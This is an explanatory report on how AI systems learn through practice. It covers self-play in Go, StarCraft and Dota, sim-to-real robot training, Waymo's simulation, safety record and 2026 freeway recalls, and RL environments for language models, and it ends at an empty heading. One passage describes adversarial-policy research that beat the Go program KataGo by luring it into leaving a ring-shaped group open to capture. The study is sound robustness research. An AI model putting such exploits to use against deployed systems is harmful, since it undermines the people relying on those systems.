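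A lead can lose its value quickly. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1. About two months after Fable 5.1's release, Moonshot was selling K3.1 Pro, which had the same score on Raschka's index, for $10, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The saving per task may be less than fivefold, since K3.1 Pro used 150 million tokens in Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with 87 million for the median model. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to K3.1 Pro's 337.

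According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, the cost of a task drops sharply once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. The newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take over more and more repetitive work.

A shortage of chips also protects the leaders. Two days after launching K3, Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers because requests were approaching its chips' capacity. While hardware is scarce, even a company with a free copy of a model can charge more than the model costs to run.

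Developers that keep their weights secret but never have the best model have the most to lose, because they pay for training as the leaders do, while their customers can download an equally good model.

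## Go, StarCraft and Dota: centuries of simulated play in weeks or months

Distillation requires a good teacher that has already been trained. A program can also improve without a teacher, by playing against copies of itself. Between 2017 and 2019, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and OpenAI used this method for three games that take people years to master. In Go, an ancient board game, two players surround territory with stones. In StarCraft II, each player builds an economy and an army in real time. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters ("heroes") try to destroy each other's base. Although the programs are old, they are still the clearest demonstration of how much practice software can fit into a short time.

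### How self-play works

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, had a neural network that took in a board position, gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win. Its weights started out random. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with three parts, which ran at the same time:

1. The best version so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it looks ahead with 1,600 simulations, which usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
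2. Software adjusts the weights to bring the network's estimates closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities closer to those from the search.
3. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new version plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55%, it becomes the new best version and generates the next games.

Leaving out a small term that stops the weights growing too large, the error that the second step reduces is

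(z − v)² − Σ π × log p.

Here z is the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of it, and π and p are the probabilities that the search and the network give to each move. The first part is large when v is far from z, and the second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that had a high probability in the search.

Each round improves the network's first guesses, so the next search starts from better ones. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the two are always evenly matched.

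When a program trains against itself, its strategies can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. If it plays only its latest version, it may forget how to beat older ones. OpenAI (2018) therefore had its Dota program, OpenAI Five, play 20% of its games against past versions.

### Results against professionals

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, running on four of Google's AI chips (TPUs) while the older version used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, by 89–11. These results are indirect but very strong evidence that AlphaGo Zero could beat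 people.

DeepMind also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

The StarCraft program, AlphaStar, did start from human games. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the first version learned to imitate players and then trained for 14 days in a league of competing agents, with 16 TPUs per agent. Each agent played up to 200 years of game time. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. It played only one of the three races on one map, and could see all its visible units without moving the camera. MaNa later beat a prototype that had to move the camera as people do and had trained for only seven days.

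The final version of AlphaStar used a camera view and played all three races. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that each of 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, or 384 TPUs in total. Some of these agents existed only to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players, while imitation alone had put it above 84%. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents had little chance to study it for weaknesses.

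OpenAI Five started from random weights and learned no moves from human games. According to OpenAI (2019), it played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) adds that it could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and that hand-written rules chose which items to buy.

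OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. OpenAI could run many copies at once, so the system played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. That includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, and without those it won 99.0%. The 42 losses came against 29 teams, so a few teams beat it more than once.

### Faster games or more games at once?

For an agent in the first version of AlphaStar, the speed-up over real time was at most

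200 years × 365 ÷ 14 days ≈ 5,200,

and for OpenAI Five it was

45,000 years ÷ (10 ÷ 12) years = 54,000.

OpenAI also gives an average of 250 years of experience a day, which counts only the days when training was running. Berner and colleagues report that restarts left 180 days of actual training, and 45,000 years divided by 180 days is 250 years a day. Over the full ten months, the average was about 150. While training was running, experience therefore accumulated about 91,000 times faster than real time.

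OpenAI Five's speed-up came entirely from running many games at once. Each game ran at about half its normal speed, because OpenAI could then fit slightly more than twice as many on its computers. In June 2018 the system used 128,000 processor cores and produced 180 years of play a day, or 65,700 times real time. That is about half a second of play per core per second, as one would expect if each core ran one half-speed game. At the later average of 250 years a day, OpenAI must have been running about 180,000 games at once.

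AlphaStar relied on parallel games too. In the final version, each agent played 16,000 matches at once. The training software processed about 50,000 of an agent's steps a second, using each step twice, and a step covered 0.37 seconds of play on average. This gives

50,000 × 0.37 ÷ 2 ≈ 9,250

seconds of play per second, so each match ran at very roughly 60% of normal speed. Over 44 days, that would add up to about 1,100 years per agent.

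Go is different because a computer needs almost no time to place a stone. AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, so a 150-move game took about a minute. If two people take two hours over a game, AlphaGo Zero played 120 times faster. DeepMind had to run about 1,100 games at a time to finish 4.9 million in three days, so the total speed-up was around 120 × 1,100, or more than 130,000.

OpenAI spent about 30% of its training budget on the processors that ran the parallel games, another 30% on the chips that chose the moves, and another 30% on updating the weights. Overheads made up the rest. The updates alone took about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of what DeepSeek later used to train V3.

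Running more games at once also has diminishing returns. In early training, when each update used eight times as much play, OpenAI's program reached a given skill level only about 2.5 times faster in calendar time, so it needed about three times as much experience in total. The speed-up seemed to improve at higher skill levels.

### How much practice does a professional need?

Greg Brockman of OpenAI, quoted in *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*, said that becoming a professional Dota player takes 12,000 to 20,000 hours of practice. That is 1.4 to 2.3 years of continuous play. The table assumes that becoming a StarCraft professional takes just as long. For Go, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) estimates that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life, while the AlphaGo that faced him had learned from 100 million or more.

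| Program | Its practice | A professional's practice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | 100 million games or more | 50,000 games | 2,000 or more |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million games | 50,000 games | about 100 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million games | 50,000 games | 580 |
| AlphaStar agent, January 2019 | up to 200 years | 1.4–2.3 years | up to 90–150 |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | 1.4–2.3 years | 20,000–33,000 |

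Only OpenAI Five needed tens of thousands of times as much practice as a person. The ratio would be five times as high if each hero's experience were counted separately. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) counts this way, converting 180 years of play a day into 900. Either method is defensible because all five heroes used the same weights.

Some of the 45,000 years of play were used to adapt to changes in the program and the game. After the match with OG, OpenAI trained a new version from scratch with the final code. This took two months and a fifth of the original's compute, and the new version beat the original in over 98% of games. If its practice fell in proportion to the compute, it needed about 9,000 years of play, still 4,000 to 6,500 times as much as a professional.

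The smaller ratios make the other programs look more efficient than they were. AlphaStar had 971,000 recorded human games to imitate, about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before every move, far more than any person could, and the table doesn't count those simulations as practice.

People also have advantages that the table leaves out. They learn from teachers and from watching others, and they start learning a game already knowing a lot about the world. AlphaGo Zero had no teacher and worked out "ladders" only late in its training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

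At 40 hours a week, a person would need six to ten years to get as much practice as a Dota professional. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, roughly a tenth of that time, but used at least 20,000 times as much practice. Trading more practice for less calendar time makes sense when an hour of practice costs a fraction of a cent, but not when each hour requires a real patient or car.

### What millions of games missed

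A program that learns from self-play practices only against versions of itself, so it can have large weaknesses against strategies those versions didn't use.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such gaps in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which was trained in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into leaving a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture. The opponent was otherwise a poor player and lost to amateurs.

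The opponent still won 72% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned to use the trick without a computer's help, and it worked on other strong Go programs too. Another team had beaten a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, with a similar method.

KataGo's developer added examples of these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attack of the same kind still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched deeply. Anyone who learns the attack can use it against every copy of KataGo, so the earlier warning about a million copies making the same mistake applies.

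### Learning from two hours of play

OpenAI described reducing the amount of experience needed for training as a next challenge for the field. Researchers have since made much progress, particularly on old Atari video games. According to background notes in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, the original Atari program outperformed professional game testers on 47% of games after hundreds of hours of play.

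A newer test, Atari 100k, allows a program only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) converts this to 1.85 hours of play, about what a person needs to become reasonably good. The test scores a program as

(program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score),

so 0 is as good as random play and 1 is average human play.

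*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes a program that scored 0.96 on this scale, averaged over the middle half of results. The program trains five networks side by side and averages their estimates of how good each action is. A single network of the same kind scored 0.84, and one about five times as large scored 0.72. The five networks needed eight times as much chip time as the one that scored 0.84.

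On this test, programs need about as much practice as people, but average play at an Atari game is a much lower standard than professional play at Dota. The programs also take far longer than two hours to learn from two hours of play. EMERALD, a method from the 2025 paper on world modelling, needed 17 hours on one graphics card to learn Breakout from 1.85 hours of play. Its speed-up was 1.85 ÷ 17, or 0.11, so it learned nine times slower than real time. Two rival methods took 27 and 75 hours.

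*Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) also found that methods needing less experience tend to take longer to run. A developer can reduce the practice needed by using more computation on each hour of it. That makes sense where practice is hard to get, but where a simulator can produce it easily, playing more games may be faster.

Some methods reduce both the play and the computation needed for training. KataGo learned with far less of each than earlier programs of its type. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) describes a method that trains a goalkeeper for the commercial game *EA SPORTS FC 25* in under a day, more than 50% faster than standard algorithms.

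### Why games suit self-play

Go has exact rules, and DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero all of them. The simulated game was the real game, so there was no sim-to-real gap. Developers of robots and driverless cars have to use imperfect simulators.

Even in games, the rules can change. Valve updates its game Dota 2 about every two weeks, and OpenAI switched to a newer version only eight days before the match with OG. OpenAI modified its trained network more than twenty times so that it could keep its skills as the game and the program itself changed. OpenAI roughly estimated that retraining from scratch each time would have taken 40 months instead of ten. XCON needed the same kind of upkeep whenever Digital brought out new products.

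Games also restart instantly, and losing one harms nobody. OpenAI Five could therefore spend its first few hours wandering the map at random and making mistakes in thousands of games at once. A trainee surgeon can't learn that way, because mistakes in surgery can injure patients.

Finally, software can determine who won without a person judging each game. Much office work has no such clear score. Even in Dota, it is hard to tell from a win or loss after 45 minutes which of roughly 20,000 actions mattered. When OpenAI trained a system on a simpler one-on-one version of the game and rewarded it only for winning, the system learned about ten times more slowly. OpenAI Five therefore also earned points during the game, for example for collecting gold and killing enemy heroes. AlphaStar's main reward was for winning, but it relied heavily on human games to find good strategies.

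## Robots and driverless cars: practice in simulation, work in the physical world

Robots face the sim-to-real gap that AlphaGo Zero avoided, because their simulators are only approximate. Programmers must estimate how slippery a cube is, how far a motor lags behind its instructions and how light falls on a table, and a robot can learn to rely on a wrong estimate.

Developers accept the gap because practice on real machines is slow and can break them. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) warn that extensive trial and error can damage a legged robot. They developed a method that needs only a modest number of trials and used it to teach a real four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk. For skills that take far more practice, developers have had to find ways to make an imperfect simulator good enough.

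### Domain randomisation and OpenAI's robot hand

Domain randomisation prepares a robot for the differences between simulation and reality by varying the simulator rather than making it more accurate. Each time the robot practises, the simulator picks new values for friction, weight, lighting and so on, so the robot can't rely on any particular value. If the ranges are wide enough, the robot can treat the real world as one more variation.

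OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand with five fingers. In 2018 the hand learned to turn a block to a given position after about 100 years of simulated practice. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how it was then trained on the Rubik's cube for roughly 13,000 simulated years, over several months of real time. Ordinary software worked out which moves would solve the puzzle, and the hand had to learn to carry them out without dropping the cube.

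If the ranges are too narrow, reality may fall outside them, and if they are wide from the start, the task may be too hard to learn at all. OpenAI therefore let software widen them during training:

1. Every setting starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. From time to time, the software sets one of them to the end of its current range and tests the hand there.
3. If the hand does well on average, that end of the range moves outwards. If it does badly, the end moves back in.

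By the end of training, the weight of the cube in OpenAI's simulation ranged from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8). A robot hand that can cope with such variation should also cope with smaller errors in the simulated physics.

The effect was clearest in the part of the system that estimated the cube's position from camera images. Without randomisation, its estimates of the cube's orientation were off by an average of 4° in simulation and 129° in reality, which is about as bad as random guessing. With randomisation, the average error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° in reality.

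Akkaya and colleagues also counted how many times in a row the hand could turn the block correctly, up to a maximum of 50:

| How OpenAI trained the hand | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by engineers, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Ranges widened by software, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Ranges widened by software, longer and on more computers | 46.7 | 32.0 |

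The first two programs had similar scores in simulation, but the one that scored slightly higher did worse in the physical world.

The ranges set by engineers came from the 2018 project, where they had worked much better. The program from that project originally averaged 18.8 turns on the real hand, but only 4.0 when OpenAI ran it again in 2019, presumably because engineers had since modified the hand and its surroundings. The program was an exact copy, but its performance depended on the details of one machine. This limits how far copying can spread physical skills, since no two robots are identical.

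With the Rubik's cube, the hand completed the full sequence of 43 moves in two of ten attempts, and at least half of it in six. With so few attempts, the true success rate for the full sequence could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The test was about as hard as a Rubik's cube can be, and most scrambled cubes take fewer moves. But these results relied on a cube with sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When the system had to estimate this from camera images, it never completed the full sequence.

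The hand kept adapting after training. Its program had a short-term memory, and practice in thousands of different simulated worlds had trained it to work out which one it was in. In simulated tests, the first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds and later flips took about 4 seconds, although the program's weights stayed the same. When the researchers wiped the memory, the hand slowed down again. The real hand could still make several moves when they put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, none of which had happened in training.

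### Walking in minutes

Training does not always take months. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes legged robots that learned to walk in minutes, several orders of magnitude faster than in earlier work. Thousands of simulated robots practised at once, and the training got harder in stages. Both the simulation and the learning ran on graphics chips. The speed came from parallel practice, as it did with OpenAI's Dota program.

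The result worked on a real robot, although the researchers were aiming for speed and say that other techniques would make it more robust. Because training was fast, they could do many runs to find out what the robot needed to learn, and remove everything else. For instance, they didn't have to specify a gait.

Simulation works better for training robots to walk than for training them to handle objects. For walking, the simulator needs only a roughly accurate model of the ground and the robot's body, and the robot can correct many errors with its next step. OpenAI's Rubik's Cube had 26 outer pieces that rubbed, snagged and snapped into place, and the researchers didn't try to match its behaviour exactly.

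### Humanoids and robot arms in 2026

By 2026, humanoid robots trained in simulation could both walk and handle objects. *FetchMan* (2026) reports that a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, walked to an object and picked it up in 73.3% of attempts, in rooms it had never seen, using only the cameras on its head and wrist. The developers used no real-world data, though DINOv3, the component that interprets the images, had already learned from a vast number of photographs.

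In *HuGo* (2026), language models wrote control programs for the same type of robot. The researchers tried the programs in simulation, then tested the three best for each of two tasks on a real G1. The best program succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts at one task and 10 of 15 at the other, close to its results in simulation, but some of the others did worse on the real robot than in simulation. A motion-capture system tracked where everything was, so the robot did not have to work this out by vision.

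Another humanoid learned to hit badminton lifts, succeeding on 90% of forehands and 70% of backhands, according to *Learning Human-Like Badminton Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026). In simulation, it reached the shuttlecock with one smooth lunge. The real robot took many quick, shuffling steps instead, but didn't fall.

Other recent results are weaker. *AffordSim* (2026) tested five methods on a real robot arm after training them only in simulation. The best method succeeded 25% of the time on average across four tasks, ranging from 40% for putting a banana on a plate to 10% for hanging a mug on a rack. The methods ranked in much the same order as in simulation, so the researchers think the low success rates are due to the difficulty of the tasks, not the simulator. These projects are hard to compare directly because each used its own tasks, but a high success rate on one task doesn't mean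 that robots can now learn any physical job in simulation.

### When a good simulated score misleads

Tests of a surgical robot provide the best measurements of how a design choice can look unimportant in simulation but prove crucial in the real world. Surgeons hold wounds open with retractors, which somebody has to keep holding. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over a retractor from a surgeon's hand. The robot learned only from simulated demonstrations. It grasped the retractor in 94% of simulated tests and 90% of 50 real ones. In 78% of the real tests, it also kept the retractor in place after the surgeon let go.

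The researchers then removed parts of the design one at a time:

| Part removed | Fall in grasping success, simulation | Fall in grasping success, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mask that marks the instrument in the camera image | 6 points | 68 points |
| Smoothing of the robot's movements | 8 points | 36 points |
| Standoff position just short of the instrument | 10 points | 22 points |

In simulation, the mask mattered least of the three. A developer with only simulated results might well have dropped it to simplify the design, and the real success rate would have been 22%. FetchMan's developers saw a similar result when they replaced DINOv3 with another image component. Success in simulation fell from 67% to 42%, but the real robot could no longer complete the task at all.

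So simulated practice can produce a working skill, but developers still need real trials to check whether it works, and those are slow. Akkaya and colleagues tested each block-turning program 500 times in simulation but only ten times on the real hand, and limited themselves to seven programs because of the cost.

### Simulated demonstrations against real ones

Many robots first learn by imitating demonstrations, which a person usually gives by steering the robot. *Zero-HLM* (2026) tests whether simulated demonstrations can replace these. The researchers trained one copy of a humanoid control model on 100 real demonstrations and another on 100 simulated ones. The first copy succeeded in 46.7% of real-world attempts and the second in 43.3%.

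A model trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded 69% of the time when the researchers changed the robot's starting point, the table's position or the objects, compared with 23% for the model trained on 100 real demonstrations. The comparison favours simulation, because the simulated set was eight times as large and covered a wider range of situations. But the main attraction of simulation is that a developer can make such a set cheaply, while a person would have to steer the robot through each extra real demonstration.

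Skills can also carry over from one simulator to another. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that practised shorter tasks in simulation with a one-armed robot. Its success rate on longer tasks it had not practised rose from 0.4% to 39.0%. In a different simulator with a two-armed robot, its success rate rose from 10.7% to 39.9% for picking things up, but only from 13.0% to 17.0% for lining up blocks.

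The gain on the longer tasks also made it practical to train on them. A model that fails 996 times out of 1,000 gets almost no reward, so it can hardly learn by trial and error. Once the model succeeded in 39% of attempts, the researchers could add the longer tasks to its training, and its success rate rose to 53.2%. Practice on easy tasks can therefore prepare a model to learn from harder ones.

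### Simulators learned from video

Engineers have to write the rules of an ordinary simulator, including the shape of every object and the physics of every collision. A learned world model is a neural network that works these out from recordings. During training, it sees part of a video, sometimes with a record of what the player or driver did, and learns to predict the next frame. It can then serve as a practice environment:

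1. The robot or program in training sees the current frame and chooses an action.
2. The world model generates the frame that would probably follow.
3. The program reacts to the new frame, and the cycle repeats.

EMERALD, the method that learned Breakout from less than two hours of play, uses a small world model of this kind. Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, learned from recordings of the game Minecraft and then practised inside its own world model. It collected diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps, without having practised in the game itself. This is evidence that practice in a world model can transfer, but only to a video game.

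Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is more general. It learned from a huge and varied collection of videos and generates realistic 3D environments that a user or program can move around in. Waymo (2026), the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has adapted it to simulate driving. Waymo's version produces camera images and lidar data, the distances its cars measure with lasers. Because Genie 3 learned from far more than Waymo's own recordings, it can generate scenes the cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

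World models tend to drift away from reality as a simulation runs. Each new frame depends on earlier ones that the model also generated, so small errors can build up until the scene no longer makes sense. Waymo says longer simulations are harder to keep stable and has developed a more efficient version of its world model for them.

A simulation can also look right but be wrong. Videos show how a wet road looks but not how well a tyre grips it, and a generated elephant might not move like a real one. Waymo's announcement shows many impressive scenes but gives no measurements of how closely they match reality or how much practising in them improves the cars' driving. For now, the measured results from robot hands and humanoids are better evidence that training in imperfect simulations can work.

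### How Waymo replays and alters real drives

Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, and its software had driven billions of miles in simulation. If "billions" means between 2 and 20 billion, that is 10 to 100 simulated miles for every real one.

Many of the simulations start from a recorded drive. One that Waymo has published begins as a real encounter with a car going the wrong way, and then continues with images that the world model generated. Engineers can change a recorded drive in several ways:

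- They can have the Waymo car behave differently, for example by driving on where it originally gave way, to see whether that would have been safe.
- They can move the other road users, add new ones, or change the traffic lights and the layout of the road.
- They can describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall, and the world model redraws the scene.

An older technique builds a 3D scene directly from the recorded images. It works well while the simulated car stays near the original route, but fails further away because no camera recorded what was there. The world model fills in the missing parts by predicting something plausible. That makes it much more flexible, but the further the engineers depart from the recording, the more they depend on its predictions.

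Waymo can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what its sensors would have detected. It could therefore use videos from Norway to prepare for winter there without first sending cars.

### Waymo's safety record on city streets

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 crashes with injuries per million miles in the same areas, while its cars had 0.67, or 82% fewer. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. Its cars also had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

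The estimate for human drivers includes an adjustment for crashes that people never report to the police, which Waymo estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. The adjustment can't explain most of the difference, because the figures for crashes that set off an airbag aren't adjusted and also show an 82% reduction.

An outside study came to a similar conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, counted only crashes that would probably have led to a police report. It found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06 per million miles.

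The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These counts include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data for that comparison.

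The evidence for the value of simulated practice is encouraging but indirect. Waymo's cars drive well on city streets, and simulation was a large part of their preparation. But they also had a lot of real driving to learn from, and nobody outside the company can tell how well they would have done with less of either. Waymo equates the 271 million miles to more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, whereas a teenager usually needs less than a year of lessons.

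### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo's safety figures cover only ordinary streets, because its cars have driven too little on freeways for a comparison. Its most serious problems of 2026 happened on freeways.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes the incidents that led to a recall. On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents and in June decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

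All the cars ran the same software, so seven of them could make much the same mistake in one day, but Waymo could also fix them all with the same update. It began rolling out new software on 16 June and finished by 29 June, far sooner than anyone could retrain several thousand taxi drivers.

The problem recurred after the update. In November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). In the same week, another car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

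Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had already halted freeway rides in California once in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

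There is no public evidence that the simulator was to blame. The recall report says that the cars failed to recognise construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It doesn't explain why the software did this, and Waymo left the field for the cause blank. The cars may have had too little practice with such closures, or the wrong kind, or the fault may have had nothing to do with practice. It is also unclear whether the November incidents had the same cause as those in spring.

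NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers an earlier recall, in May, for a different problem. On faster roads, the cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

### What real-world data is still needed for

Developers need real measurements to build a simulator. OpenAI recorded how the joints of its real robot hand moved, found that the simulated joints moved differently, and added artificial tendons to the simulation to correct this. The hand's performance improved significantly. Domain randomisation makes such measurements less critical, but the ranges OpenAI used for it still started from measured values.

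Real use also reveals situations that developers have overlooked or misjudged. Once Waymo has recorded a car driving into a construction zone, it can replay the event with different cones, signs and weather as often as it likes. Simulation is very good at producing variations on a known problem, but developers may still need to drive real cars on real roads to find the problem.

Rare accidents are the hardest case. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, the chance that it would drive M miles without a fatal crash would be

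e^(−M ÷ 100 million).

A car that was only as safe as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Even a car with no fatal crashes would therefore need about that many real miles before its record was convincing evidence that it was safer than people. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately, and its total mileage combines many versions of the software, some of which it no longer uses.

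More simulated miles alone can't make up the difference, because the number of fatal crashes in a simulation depends on how often the simulator creates dangerous situations, and only real data can show how often those occur. Waymo partly worked around this by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This kind of test can get useful evidence from a few crashes, but it still depends on real crashes having happened, and its results are only as reliable as the simulation of how the other car would have reacted.

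## Simulated offices and codebases: training language models by practice

Much professional work happens on a computer, and it can be simulated far more accurately than driving. A codebase is already software, so an exact copy behaves like the original. The rest of the job is harder to imitate, including colleagues, vague instructions and a way to tell whether the work was good.

Developers increasingly use simulated office and programming tasks for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows text prediction. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o. If so, about 18 months of improvement came from training after text prediction.

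### What a practice environment contains

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter. They define an environment as the setting plus the actions a model can take in it, such as running commands or clicking buttons. A task is an instruction plus a grader, which scores the result. They give these examples:

| Environment | Task | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a code repository | Fix a bug | The repository's tests pass |
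| Copy of Airbnb's website | Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates | The answer is correct |
| Copy of a Bloomberg terminal, which supplies financial data | Work out five-year growth rates for several companies | The figures match the correct ones |
| Copy of Excel | Build a table of revenue by region | The table matches a reference solution |

One simulated copy of Excel can support hundreds of training tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one. Developers can also connect copies of different applications. For example, a simulated colleague might send a Slack message halfway through a coding task to ask for a different feature.

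Software engineers build the environments, but doctors, lawyers and finance professionals help write the tasks and decide what the grader should reward. When a task has no single right answer, the grader may be another language model that scores the work against a list of criteria.

### One coding task, from first attempt to weight change

Suppose a library of date functions wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. A volunteer once fixed this and added a test for the length of February 1900. The volunteer's proposed change, which programmers call a pull request, contains a description of the problem, a solution and a way to check it. A developer can turn it into practice as follows:

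1. Software installs the library as it was before the fix, inside a container (a sealed-off virtual computer). It runs the tests without the fix and then with it. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails at first, the fix makes every failing test pass, and the fix breaks nothing else.
2. The developer starts 64 instances of the model, each in its own container, and gives them the description but not the solution.
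3. Each instance reads the files, edits the code and runs it until it stops or reaches a limit. Software picks the model's tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
4. The grader runs the tests in every container. An attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Say four pass.
5. Software compares the scores and adjusts the weights.

For the last step, a common method called GRPO gives each attempt an "advantage":

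advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Here the average is 4 ÷ 64 = 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so each success gets a score of +3.87 and each failure −0.26. The software then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely. It combines these changes with those from other tasks, and the next attempts use the new weights.

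All the tokens in an attempt get the same advantage. If a successful instance first spent ten minutes editing the wrong file, the update reinforces those edits as much as the line that fixed the bug. The effects of such irrelevant steps average out only over many attempts.

If all 64 attempts at a task pass or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the pass rate reaches around 70%, a developer might drop the task for harder ones.

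Suitable tasks are fairly scarce. SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, started from 450,000 pull requests and kept 21,336, or less than 5%. Another project, SWE-smith, creates tasks by breaking working code. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Kourabi and Patel believe companies are buying defunct start-ups for their private code.

Practice accumulates quickly once the tasks exist. Moonshot's systems can run more than 10,000 instances at once. Suppose each writes 100 tokens a second and needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, as GPT-5 did. Together, 10,000 instances would do roughly 10 to 100 years of work a day, compared with OpenAI Five's average of 250 years of Dota a day. But if they attempt every task 64 times, a day's practice covers only two months to a year and a half of different work.

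### What the practice costs

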